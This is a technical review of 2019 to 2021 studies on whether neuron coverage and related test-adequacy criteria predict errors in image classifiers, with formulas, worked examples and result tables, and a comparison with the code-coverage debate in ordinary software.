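# Does neuron coverage predict faults in image classifiers? The studies of 2019 to 2021 and what they imply for red-teaming language models

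## What is neuron coverage, and why was it expected to find faults?

Neuron coverage is a score for a test suite, the set of inputs used to test a neural network. It is the share of the network's internal computing units, or neurons, that respond strongly to at least one input in the suite. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced it by analogy with code coverage, which measures how much of a program its tests have run. Nobody can test an image classifier on every possible picture, so testers want some sign that a suite is thorough. Neuron coverage offered such a sign, and anyone with access to the network can compute it without labeling images. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups of software engineers checked whether suites with higher coverage expose more errors or help to build more robust networks. Most found a weak relation, no relation, or a negative one.

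### Classifiers, neurons and code coverage

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. The network receives the picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a gray picture and three per pixel for a color one. It then computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label. A last step called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people treat as probabilities, and the classifier returns the label with the highest number. Much of the early evidence comes from two collections of pictures. MNIST holds 70,000 small gray images of handwritten digits, with ten labels. ImageNet holds more than a million photographs, with 1,000 labels in the version that most tests use.

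Layers of neurons lie between the pixels and the logits. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The most common function, ReLU, keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that picture, and it becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels on a large set of example pictures. In many image networks, one neuron applies the same small filter at every position in the picture and so produces a grid of numbers. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) averages the grid to give such a neuron a single activation. LeNet-1, an early digit classifier, has 52 neurons, while ResNet-50, which classifies photographs, has about 94,000.

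Testers of ordinary programs can record which statements and branches a test suite runs. Statement coverage is the percentage of statements that run at least once. Branch coverage measures the same thing for the outcomes of each decision, and path coverage for whole routes through the program. A test that never runs a faulty line cannot reveal the fault in it. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves only on one particular input value. Random tests would almost certainly miss it, while a coverage report would show the line that no test had reached. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) points out that coverage also makes progress easy to quantify and test generation easier to automate. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European space standard that requires 100% statement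 coverage for software at two critical levels.

Code coverage is popular, but how well it predicts the discovery of bugs is not fully settled. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, noted that earlier studies had reached no consensus. They found that coverage correlated moderately to highly with a test suite's effectiveness when they ignored the suite's size, but only weakly to moderately when they controlled for it (quoted in the research blog It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021).

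Correlations in this literature are mostly rank correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity rises with another, whatever the shape of the curve. They range from -1, when one quantity always falls as the other rises, to 1, when both always rise together. Spearman's rho is calculated from the ranks of the values. If there are no ties, it equals 1 - 6Σd²/(n(n² - 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of items in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose four test suites rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by coverage and 2, 1, 3, 4 by errors found. Rho is 0.8, and tau is 0.67 because one of the six pairs is in opposite orders. By a common convention, an absolute value below 0.4 is weak, 0.4 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.7 is strong.

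### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

Testing whether a score tracks errors requires a supply of errors. Good classifiers make few on ordinary test pictures, so most studies create them deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the network gets it wrong. The change is slight, and often a person would not notice it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made one ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Gradient attacks find such inputs using derivatives of the loss, a number used in training that is large when the network's output is wrong. The derivative of the loss with respect to a pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel makes the output worse.

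Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fix in advance how far any pixel may move from its original value. Each step then has the form

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sgn(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

where x(t) is the picture after t steps, y its correct label, L the loss and α the step size. The sign function sgn keeps only the direction of each pixel's derivative. The projection Π pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to the permitted limit. The attack starts from a random point near the original picture, and an attacker can restart it many times. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several pictures and ended at nearly the same loss every time, which led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do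 much better. An older method, FGSM, amounts to a single large step of the same kind.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, or CW, sets no limit in advance and looks for the smallest change that works. For a picture x and a wrong label that the attacker has chosen as the target, it searches for the change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

while every pixel stays within its valid range. The first term is the size of the change. The second, f, is the amount by which the highest logit among the other labels exceeds the target's logit, or zero once the target has caught up. The constant c sets the balance between them. If it is too small the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large the attack succeeds with needlessly big changes, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that produces the target label. With this method they found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks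 with a defense that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

Either attack produces thousands of error-revealing inputs, but many of them may share a single fault, meaning an underlying cause of wrong outputs. Pei and colleagues warn that anyone can generate many failing images with the same root cause by making tiny changes to one of them. The early papers nevertheless often use "defect" or "erroneous behavior" for the wrong outputs themselves.

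### From activations to scores

Let N be the set of neurons in a network, T the test suite, out(n, x) the activation of neuron n on input x, and t a threshold that the tester picks. Writing |A| for the number of members of a set A, neuron coverage is

NC(T, t) = |{ n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T }| / |N|

The formula in *DeepXplore* has "for all x" where it should have "for at least one x", but the text makes clear that a single input is enough to cover a neuron. Layers differ in the range of their activations, so Pei and colleagues first rescale them. For each input, they subtract the layer's lowest activation and divide by the layer's range. The most active neuron in a layer therefore always gets 1 and the least active 0, however strongly the layer responds as a whole. No principle determines the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a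 Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, call the choice an open issue in the early research, which used 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75.

Ma and colleagues objected to using one threshold for all neurons and to rescaling activations by input. A single threshold ignores that some neurons vary little around a high value while others vary widely around a low one. With rescaling, a value of 0.3 stands for different activations in different pictures. They instead ran the training data through the network once and recorded the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, low(n) and high(n). They call the interval between the two the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region. They propose five criteria, the first three of which use these bounds.

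K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's interval into k equal sections and counts the sections that some test input reaches:

KMNC(T, k) = (Σ over n ∈ N of the number of sections of n that T reaches) / (k · |N|)

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts the excursions outside the interval. Let Upper be the set of neurons that exceed high(n) on at least one test input, and Lower the set that fall below low(n) on at least one:

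NBC(T) = (|Upper| + |Lower|) / (2 · |N|)

Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) keeps only the upper side:

SNAC(T) = |Upper| / |N|

The remaining two need no bounds. Let top(k, x, i) be the k most active neurons of layer i on input x. Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that ever belong to such a group:

TKNC(T, k) = |union of top(k, x, i) over all x ∈ T and all layers i| / |N|

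Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) is a plain count of the different combinations that occur across the network's l layers:

TKNP(T, k) = |{ (top(k, x, 1), …, top(k, x, l)) : x ∈ T }|

An invented example shows how the scores behave for a single layer of four neurons and a suite of three pictures. The last row gives each neuron's range on the training data.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
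|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Picture 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Picture 3 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Training range | 0 to 4 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 8 |

Neuron coverage (NC) is calculated after rescaling each row. Picture 1 becomes 1.0, 0.2, 0, 0.5; picture 2 becomes 0.25, 1.0, 0, 0.5; and picture 3 becomes 1.0, 0.2, 0, 0.6. At a threshold of 0.2, neurons A, B and D each pass on at least one picture, so NC is 3/4. At 0.75, only A and B pass, so NC is 2/4. A raw activation of 3.0 rescales to 1.0 in picture 1 but to 0.6 in picture 3, so at the 0.75 threshold it counts only in picture 1. Ma and colleagues criticize this effect.

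With k = 2, KMNC splits each neuron's training range in half. The suite reaches both halves for A and B but only the lower half for C and D, so it covers 6 of 8 sections and KMNC is 0.75. Only neuron A exceeds its training maximum, on picture 3, so SNAC is 1/4. With k = 1, TKNC counts the most active neuron on each picture, which is A on pictures 1 and 3 and B on picture 2, so TKNC is 2/4. Removing picture 3 would lower SNAC to zero and leave every other score unchanged, so an input can raise one criterion's score without raising another's. The calculation never uses the correct labels, so the scores would be the same whether the classifier was right about all three pictures or wrong about all three.

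### The evidence the proposers gave

*DeepXplore* describes a program that generates tests as well as a way of scoring them. The program takes several networks that do the same job, starts from an input on which they agree, and modifies it by gradient steps until one network disagrees with the others. Disagreement serves as the oracle, the means of deciding that an output is wrong, because at least one of the networks must then be in error. The quantity it maximizes is

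(the other networks' scores for the original label) - λ₁ · (one chosen network's score for it) + λ₂ · (the activation of a neuron not yet covered)

The program produced between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of fifteen networks, starting from 2,000 inputs per network. The networks covered digits, photographs, driving, malicious PDF files and Android apps. In one disagreement, a driving network turned correctly at a bend but steered into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. These results show that the program finds errors, but not what the coverage term contributes, so Pei and colleagues ran further experiments to test that.

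They first compared neuron coverage with code coverage on ten random test inputs per network. The ten inputs ran 100% of the lines of Python code for every network, while neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 never went above 34%, and on ImageNet stayed at 1.5% or less. Next they counted shared neurons in a digit classifier of 268 neurons. Of about 84 active neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. They concluded that neuron coverage gives "a good estimation of the numbers and types of DNN rules exercised". The first comparison rules out code coverage as a measure for networks, since the same few lines of code run whatever the image, but it has no bearing on errors. The second has none either, because it shows only that activations carry information about the digit, which they must for the network to classify it.

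Pei and colleagues also tested whether the coverage term made the generated images more diverse. They ran their generator on 2,000 digit images with the term on (λ₂ = 1) and off (λ₂ = 0), in three runs. Turning it on raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point. They measured diversity as the average distance between the generated images and their starting images, which rose from 237.9 to 283.3 in the first run, from 194.6 to 253.2 in the second and from 170.8 to 182.7 in the third. The number of disagreements fell each time, by 10 to 14 percent (871 to 776 in the first run). They interpreted this to mean that the coverage term produces fewer repeats of the same root cause and a wider range of failures. That may be so, but they did not count root causes. Their measure shows only how far each image moved from its starting image, and images can all move a long way and still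 fail for the same reason.

Finally, they retrained three digit classifiers, adding 100 generated images to the 60,000 originals and labeling each new image by a majority vote of the networks. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. This may be the paper's most attractive result for practitioners, but it is weak support for coverage because they compared the generated images with images from other sources, not with images from the same generator without the coverage term.

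*DeepTest* applied the idea to single networks that steer cars. Tian and colleagues assumed that a network behaves alike on inputs with similar neuron coverage, so a tester needs only one sample from each such group, or equivalence class. To support this, they computed the Spearman correlation between each road image's coverage and the steering angle the network gave for it. The correlations for three models were -0.10, -0.11 and 0.78, all statistically significant. They concluded that coverage tracks the diversity of inputs and outputs and can therefore guide test generation. However, two of the three correlations are very weak, and the signs differ. More importantly, the experiment measured steering angles rather than errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues later credited *DeepTest* with preliminary evidence that coverage correlates with defect detection, but this experiment does not support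 that claim.

The test generator in *DeepTest* applies random pairs of changes, such as blur, rotation or a shift in brightness, to a road image and keeps the result if it activates new neurons. This guided search was effective at raising coverage. In one network, 100 original images covered 46% of the neurons, 7,000 unguided variants covered 75%, and 254 guided ones covered 88%. Because a car should steer much the same way in fog as in clear weather, Tian and colleagues flagged an error when the steering angle strayed too far from the human driver's. At their main setting they reported 6,339 errors over three models, of which they judged 130 to be false alarms. The guided search produced 820 of the errors, and simulated fog produced 4,448 from a much larger pool of images. They did not count the errors in an equal number of unguided combinations, which would have isolated the value of guidance.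 The reported retraining gains of up to 46% came from images with added fog and rain, not from the guided search.

Ma and colleagues tested whether adding inputs that cause errors raises coverage. They generated adversarial examples for five networks with four attacks, added each batch to the original test set, and recomputed their coverage criteria. Coverage generally went up. The results for LeNet-4, a digit classifier with 148 neurons, show the typical direction of change. In the table, JSMA is an attack that alters a few influential pixels.

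| Criterion | Original test set | With JSMA examples | With CW examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC (k = 10,000) | 39.7% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| NBC | 9.1% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| SNAC | 13.5% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| TKNC (k = 1) | 62.2% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| TKNP (k = 1) | 787 | 1,395 | 1,389 |

Ma and colleagues argued that because adversarial examples reveal defects, boosting coverage "could to some extent enhance the fault detection ability" of a suite. They cautioned that higher coverage does not necessarily reveal new defects, in networks or in ordinary programs. That caveat deserves more weight than the inference, because even if adversarial examples raise coverage, most inputs that raise it could be harmless. Each enlarged suite also held twice as many images as the original, and extra images can never lower these scores. The CW results also fit the argument poorly. Ma and colleagues call CW arguably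 the most effective of the four attacks, yet its examples left SNAC unchanged. They suggest that its changes are small enough to disturb the inside of the network less.

They ran the same comparison on the original neuron coverage at four thresholds and found it almost identical with and without adversarial examples. They took this as a reason to prefer finer criteria. The result is also the first published sign that a test suite can gain thousands of error-revealing inputs without visibly changing its neuron coverage.

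Tools such as DeepHunter still adopted the finer criteria to steer test generation, and other researchers devised surprise coverage, which measures how widely test inputs vary in their distance from the training data. The rationale still came from ordinary software, where covering more statements raises the probability of finding problems, as *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) puts it. Yan and colleagues explain that developers who write tests for higher coverage of a program find and fix more bugs, so its quality rises steadily with coverage. Nobody had established that the same holds for neural networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues call it an implicit assumption that increasing neuron coverage improves a test suite. None of the three founding papers tested this directly by building many suites, scoring each one's coverage, and counting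 the errors each revealed.

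## Does higher coverage mean more errors when test sets are the same size?

An early study found no sign that coverage tracks errors on natural inputs, meaning inputs that nobody has altered. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a short paper in the new-ideas track of a software engineering conference, examined criteria that count the internal parts of a network that a test suite exercises. On two datasets, it compared the coverage of natural test sets with the number of inputs the network got wrong. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) summarizes the result as no correlation.

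Li and colleagues also looked at where adversarial examples fall. Together, the sections that KMNC counts divide the network's possible internal states into a huge number of small cells. Adversarial examples turned up throughout this space, while the available natural inputs occupied it very sparsely. Filling more cells therefore does not bring a tester closer to a particular region that holds the errors. Li and colleagues concluded that earlier tools had found errors because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they reached high coverage. The results in *DeepXplore* fit this conclusion, since Pei and colleagues found fewer disagreements with the coverage term switched on.

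*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) disputes the result on natural inputs. It concedes that the criticism may hold for the DeepGauge criteria, but reports that a different measure, which counts the combinations of values that one dataset contains and another lacks, does relate to performance on natural data. The paper states that its results "clearly falsify" the experiments of Li and colleagues. This goes too far, because a difference between two datasets is not one of the criteria they were criticizing. Still, Li and colleagues' short paper used only two datasets, which is a weak basis for a general conclusion, and larger studies followed.

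### Why the size of the suite matters

Larger test sets tend to have higher coverage and contain more errors, so size alone may explain a relation between the two, which would make size a confounder. Size could also explain why coverage rose when Ma and colleagues enlarged their test sets.

Junjie Chen, Ming Yan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* that this was a real possibility. They measured the KMNC of 5,000 test images on ResNet-20, a network that sorts the small color photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They then added either the other 5,000 natural test images or 5,000 adversarial examples from the CW attack. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Ming Yan, Junjie Chen and colleagues, 2023), a revision of the study, repeated the comparison with the digit classifier LeNet-5.

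| Network | KMNC of 5,000 natural images | With 5,000 more natural images | With 5,000 CW examples instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 58.53% | 64.50% | 63.83% |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 61.53% | 68.77% | 65.87% |

The middle column shows that ordinary images, most of which the network classifies correctly, raise coverage more than adversarial examples do. Someone who saw only the first and last columns would attribute the rise in coverage to the adversarial examples. These are single comparisons with one criterion and one attack, but they are enough to show that the earlier experiments could not separate the effect of errors from the effect of test set size.

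### The 2020 study: suites of equal size

To remove the confound, Junjie Chen and colleagues compared only suites with the same number of inputs. They used nine networks, each paired with one dataset. Six were image classifiers: LeNet-5 on MNIST, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), and VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Two networks steered cars from road images, and one recognized spoken words.

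For each pair, they generated as many adversarial examples as there were natural test inputs. To build a suite, they drew a random number between 0 and 1 and used it as the share of natural inputs, with adversarial inputs making up the rest. At 0.3, a suite of 1,000 holds 300 natural inputs and 700 adversarial ones. They built 500 suites for each combination of network, attack and suite size (100, 500 or 1,000 inputs). The experiments ran for more than six months.

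Across the 500 suites, they calculated Spearman's rho between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs in the suite, and between coverage and the share of error-revealing inputs. The two shares differ because the network classifies some adversarial inputs correctly and misclassifies some natural ones.

Each image classifier faced four attacks: FGSM, CW, JSMA and BIM, which repeats the FGSM step many times. The steering networks faced two kinds of alteration, blocked patches and changed lighting, and the speech network faced one attack designed for audio. That makes 29 combinations of network and attack. For suites of 1,000, the table shows how many correlations with the adversarial share reached 0.4, the lower limit of a moderate correlation, and the lowest and highest values.

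| Criterion | Combinations at 0.4 or above | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC (threshold 0.5) | 0 of 29 | -0.86 | 0.34 |
| TKNC (k = 3) | 2 of 29 | -0.98 | 0.53 |
| KMNC (k = 1,000) | 1 of 29 | -0.99 | 0.58 |
| NBC | 3 of 29 | -0.67 | 0.79 |
| SNAC | 5 of 29 | -0.65 | 0.81 |

The original neuron coverage never reached a moderate positive correlation. KMNC reached one in 3.45% of combinations, was weakly positive in 20.69%, had no significant correlation in 31.03%, and was negative in 44.83%. SNAC did best of the five criteria, with 17.24% moderate or stronger and only 10.34% negative, but its most common result was still no significant correlation. The adversarial share of the test sets ranged from nearly nothing to nearly everything, which was wide enough to reveal any useful sensitivity to adversarial inputs.

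Junjie Chen and colleagues give a reason to discount some of the better results for NBC and SNAC, the two criteria that measure activations outside the training range. CW, BIM and JSMA make only small changes to an image, while FGSM can make larger ones that leave it far from anything natural. On ResNet-20, SNAC correlated at 0.72 with the share of FGSM examples but only 0.14 with the share of CW examples. A criterion that responds mainly to crude changes may be detecting the image's unnatural appearance rather than the error.

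The strongly negative values are harder to dismiss as noise. On one of the steering networks, TKNC and KMNC fell almost steadily as altered images replaced natural ones, with correlations of -0.98 and -0.99. A tester who chose suites with higher coverage would have picked the ones with fewer altered images nearly every time. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what coverage is for. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) questions whether a suite with many errors should score higher, since it may concentrate on edge cases and leave most of the input space untested.

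Several details of the design made little difference. The trends were similar at all three suite sizes, though clearer in the larger suites. When the group sampled without replacement on ResNet-20 with JSMA, structural coverage still had no positive relation to the adversarial share. Sign-Sign coverage, a more elaborate criterion that tracks how a change of sign in one neuron affects a neuron in the next layer, did no better, with a correlation of -0.54 in a small test on VGG-16.

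Results for the second outcome, the share of error-revealing inputs, were nearly the same. Most adversarial examples fooled the networks, so this share rose and fell with the share of adversarial examples. For LeNet-5 under the CW attack, the correlations were identical to two decimal places. ResNet-50 under the same attack was an exception. Its correlation for KMNC rose from 0.24 to 0.66 and for SNAC from 0.12 to 0.50, while for TKNC it fell from -0.71 to -0.90. Criteria that disagree this sharply about the same suites would be difficult to use.

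### Suites of natural inputs only

Many testers care more about the mistakes a network makes on ordinary inputs than about those it makes on adversarial examples, so Junjie Chen and colleagues built another 500 suites of each size from natural inputs alone. They calculated 61 correlations between coverage and the share of errors, using the five structural criteria and two versions of surprise coverage. Of these, 73.77% were not significant, 21.31% were weakly positive and 4.92% were negative. None was moderate or stronger.

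This result is weaker evidence than the result with mixed suites, although it looks like the most relevant one in the study. The group point out that many of the networks make few natural errors, so random suites have almost the same share of them. LeNet-5, for example, was right on 98.68% of test images, so a random suite of 1,000 contains about 13 errors, and 95% of suites contain between about 6 and 20. The share of errors also varies little for less accurate networks. VGG-19 was right on 64.73% of its test images, so a suite contains about 353 errors, usually between roughly 323 and 382, or about 32% to 38% of the suite.

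Correlations shrink when one of the quantities hardly varies, even if the two are related. A stronger test would use natural suites built to have very different error rates. Until someone runs that test, we can conclude little from a null result on random natural suites about whether coverage and errors are related. This may also apply to the result of Li and colleagues.

### Surprise coverage

The same study tested surprise coverage, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019. This criterion is based on how unusual the network's internal response to an input is compared with its responses to the training data, rather than on a count of parts of the network. The tester chooses one layer and records its activations, a(x), for each input x. There are two ways to turn these activations into a surprise value.

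Likelihood-based surprise uses a density f, estimated from the activations of training inputs whose label matches the network's prediction for x:

LSA(x) = -log f(a(x))

The value is high when the response falls where few training responses fell. Distance-based surprise compares two distances:

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) - a(p)‖ / ‖a(p) - a(q)‖

Here p is the training input nearest to x in the class that the network predicts for x, and q is the training input nearest to p in any other class. A value above 1 means that x is farther from p than p is from q.

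Surprise coverage divides the interval from a lower bound L to an upper bound U into n equal sections and counts those that the suite reaches:

SC(T) = (number of sections that contain the surprise value of at least one x ∈ T) / n

The likelihood version is LSC and the distance version is DSC. A suite scores highly if its inputs range from familiar to very strange. The bound U lets a tester exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple when testing a traffic-sign classifier.

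With n at 1,000, LSC did much better than structural coverage. Its correlation with the adversarial share was moderate or stronger in 13 of the 29 combinations. The correlation was 0.91 or 0.92 on LeNet-5 for all four attacks, 0.99 on both steering networks, and 0.80 on the speech network, but it ranged from -0.25 to 0.19 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. DSC, which does not apply to the steering networks, had a moderate or stronger correlation in 5 of 25 combinations, and its correlation on CIFAR-100 was between -0.69 and -0.74.

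Junjie Chen and colleagues traced the poor results to two problems. With VGG-16, many adversarial inputs had higher surprise values than natural ones, but these values were so close together that they fell into a few sections and added little coverage. In other networks, such as ResNet-50, adversarial and natural inputs had similar surprise values. The researchers attributed this partly to the networks' low accuracy, because the calculation compares an input with training data from the class the network predicts, and that class is often wrong.

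The choice of upper bound, U, is a more serious difficulty. In the main experiment, the group followed advice from the inventors of surprise coverage and set U to the largest surprise value among all the test inputs. When they lowered U to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the LSC correlation on LeNet-5 with FGSM fell from 0.91 to 0.08, and with the other three attacks it became negative. On ResNet-20 with FGSM, it fell from 0.71 to -0.86.

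The group describe this as a relatively slight change to the bound, but it may remove the inputs that made the criterion work. Half of the pool was adversarial, and if those inputs had the highest surprise values, they would make up most of the excluded tenth. The main setting has the opposite bias, because adversarial inputs widen the interval, which leaves natural ones concentrated in its lower sections. There is no established rule for setting U for a new network. LSC can separate natural from adversarial inputs very well on simple tasks, but a tester could not know in advance whether a given setting would do so.

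### The 2023 revision: errors and classes

The revised study reached a more favorable conclusion. Ming Yan and colleagues dropped ImageNet and added new networks, including a text classifier, for a total of ten pairs. They also added importance-driven coverage, which considers only the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions. Each suite now held 800 inputs. They set the share of error-revealing inputs directly, at a random value between 0 and 70%, instead of mixing natural and adversarial inputs at random. They also made sure every suite for a classifier contained all the classes.

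Under these conditions structural coverage again did badly. TKNC had a moderate or stronger positive correlation with the error share in 10% of combinations, and KMNC's correlation was strongly negative in most classifiers. LSC and DSC had moderate or stronger correlations in almost all combinations, and on LeNet-5 both reached 0.97 or 0.98. The correlations still depended on U. On ResNet-20 they fell steadily as the group excluded the top 2%, 4% and so on up to 10% of surprise values.

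The steering networks gave higher correlations than the classifiers, which the group attribute to a finer measure of error, since a steering angle can be slightly or badly wrong but a label is either right or wrong. But the sign of the correlation varied. On one steering network, neuron coverage correlated with the error share at 0.65 when the errors came from blocked patches and at -0.76 when they came from changed lighting. A tester who does not know what kind of error to expect could not tell whether high coverage was a good sign.

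The two versions have a larger inconsistency. In 2020, the correlation between KMNC and the error share on LeNet-5 was between 0.13 and 0.58, depending on the attack. In 2023, on the same dataset and a similar LeNet-5, it was between -0.85 and -0.97. Ming Yan and colleagues explain the negative values by saying that error-revealing inputs push activations toward the ends of each neuron's range, so many inputs fall into the same few sections. But that would have applied in 2020 too. The group wrote their own KMNC code for the first version and adapted code from its inventors for the revision. The test suites also differed in size and composition. Whatever the cause, the reversal suggests that KMNC results depend on details that ought not to matter.

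The revision's favorable results came from varying the number of classes in a suite. The researchers sorted the classes into ten groups and built suites that covered from one to all ten groups, while holding the size at 800 and the error share at 50%. Neuron coverage rose with the number of classes in all 24 combinations of image classifier and attack, with correlations from 0.65 to 1.00. For TKNC, the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 1.00. KMNC was less reliable (0.01 to 0.99), and LSC tended to fall (-0.83 to 0.25).

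This happens because different classes activate different neurons. *DeepXplore* similarly found that two images of the same digit share more active neurons than images of two different digits. The very high correlations need some caution, though, because each is calculated from only ten points, the median coverage at each number of classes. Taking medians removes the variation between individual suites, so the correlations describe a trend but don't measure how accurately one could infer a single suite's range of classes from its coverage.

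Ming Yan and colleagues then compared coverage with errors again, using test suites drawn from only one tenth of the classes, and the results changed considerably. The table gives the correlations between coverage and the error share for errors from the CW attack.

| Network | NC, all classes | NC, one tenth | TKNC, all classes | TKNC, one tenth | KMNC, all classes | KMNC, one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
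| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | -0.05 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.80 | -0.94 | 0.79 |
| LeNet-5 (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.08 | 0.86 | -0.02 | 0.79 | -0.82 | 0.71 |
| AlexNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.98 | -0.96 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | -0.03 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.85 | -0.75 | 0.32 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | -0.58 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.89 | -0.95 | -0.72 |
| ResNet-32 (CIFAR-100) | -0.16 | 0.67 | -0.33 | 0.12 | -0.51 | -0.53 |

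If a suite contains only images of the digit 3 and the network misclassifies one as an 8, its internal response resembles that to a real 8. This activates neurons that the other images did not, so coverage rises. In a suite with all ten digits, real 8s have already covered those neurons, so the same mistake adds no coverage. Consistent with this, the correlation on LeNet-5 weakened as the group added more classes.

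They recommend using structural coverage to generate tests from one class at a time, then switching to surprise coverage once the tests are diverse. As a demonstration, they used neuron coverage to guide the alteration of 200 digit images and produced more errors when those images came from fewer classes. They did not compare guided with unguided alteration, so the demonstration does not show how much the guidance contributed.

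The recommendation also has a practical problem. Coverage is attractive partly because a tester can calculate it without labels. But someone who has assembled a suite of only 3s already knows the right answer for every image, and can count the errors directly, without using coverage, by counting the predictions that are not 3. The finding is more useful as an explanation of what raises coverage. Neuron coverage responds to the variety of classes that the network appears to recognize, and errors raise it only when they add to that variety.

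### The same dispute in ordinary software

The idea that researchers should hold size constant came from the study of ordinary programs, where it is also controversial. Inozemtseva and Holmes took five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines of code and drew tests at random from each program's existing suite to build 31,000 smaller suites of 3 to 3,000 tests. They measured effectiveness with mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change, such as a reversed condition. A suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails on it.

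When they ignored test suite size, Kendall's tau between coverage and the share of mutants detected was 0.79 to 0.95. Holding size constant always lowered the correlation, but by widely varying amounts. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from 0.80–0.85 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to 0.46–0.85, depending on the suite size and the type of coverage. More demanding types of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than simple statement coverage. They advised developers to use coverage to find untested code, not as a target.

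In the same year, Gopinath and colleagues compared 250 Java projects and reached a different conclusion. They found that statement coverage strongly predicted the detection of mutants and that suite size added nothing to the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes doubted that size added nothing, because size and coverage are so closely correlated that it may be impossible to separate their contributions in a statistical model.

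Holmes and Gopinath later tried together to resolve the contradiction. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Yiqun Chen, Rahul Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers should not fix the size of suites. Developers write tests to exercise a new feature or to reach untested code, not to reach a certain number of tests, and the suite grows as a result. If developers write more tests because they want coverage, and the additional tests find more faults, then size is part of how coverage works, and holding it constant removes some of the effect under study. A drop in the correlation when size is held constant does not show whether size is part of coverage's effect or a confounder.

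They also identify a statistical trap. In studies of real faults, a suite either detects a given fault or does not. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between such a yes-or-no outcome and a normally distributed score cannot reach 1. If p is the probability that a suite detects the fault, the maximum is

r_max = exp(-z²/2) / √(2πp(1 - p))

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is about 0.8 when p is 0.5 and only 0.58 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. Fixing the size of random suites can make p extreme. For a pool of N tests, of which K detect the fault, a random suite of n tests has

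p = 1 - C(N - K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One fault in their data had 23 detecting tests in a pool of 6,068. A random tenth of the pool detects it 91% of the time, so even a perfect criterion could not have a correlation above 0.56. By the usual labels, researchers would call that moderate at best.

Yiqun Chen and colleagues instead compared suites selected for coverage with random suites of the same size. They selected tests one at a time, keeping a test only if it covered something new, and made the comparison at each step. They did this 100 times for each of 231 real faults in Java programs. On average, the suites selected for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. This is compatible with the low correlations at fixed size, because random suites of the same size may differ too little in coverage to show its benefit.

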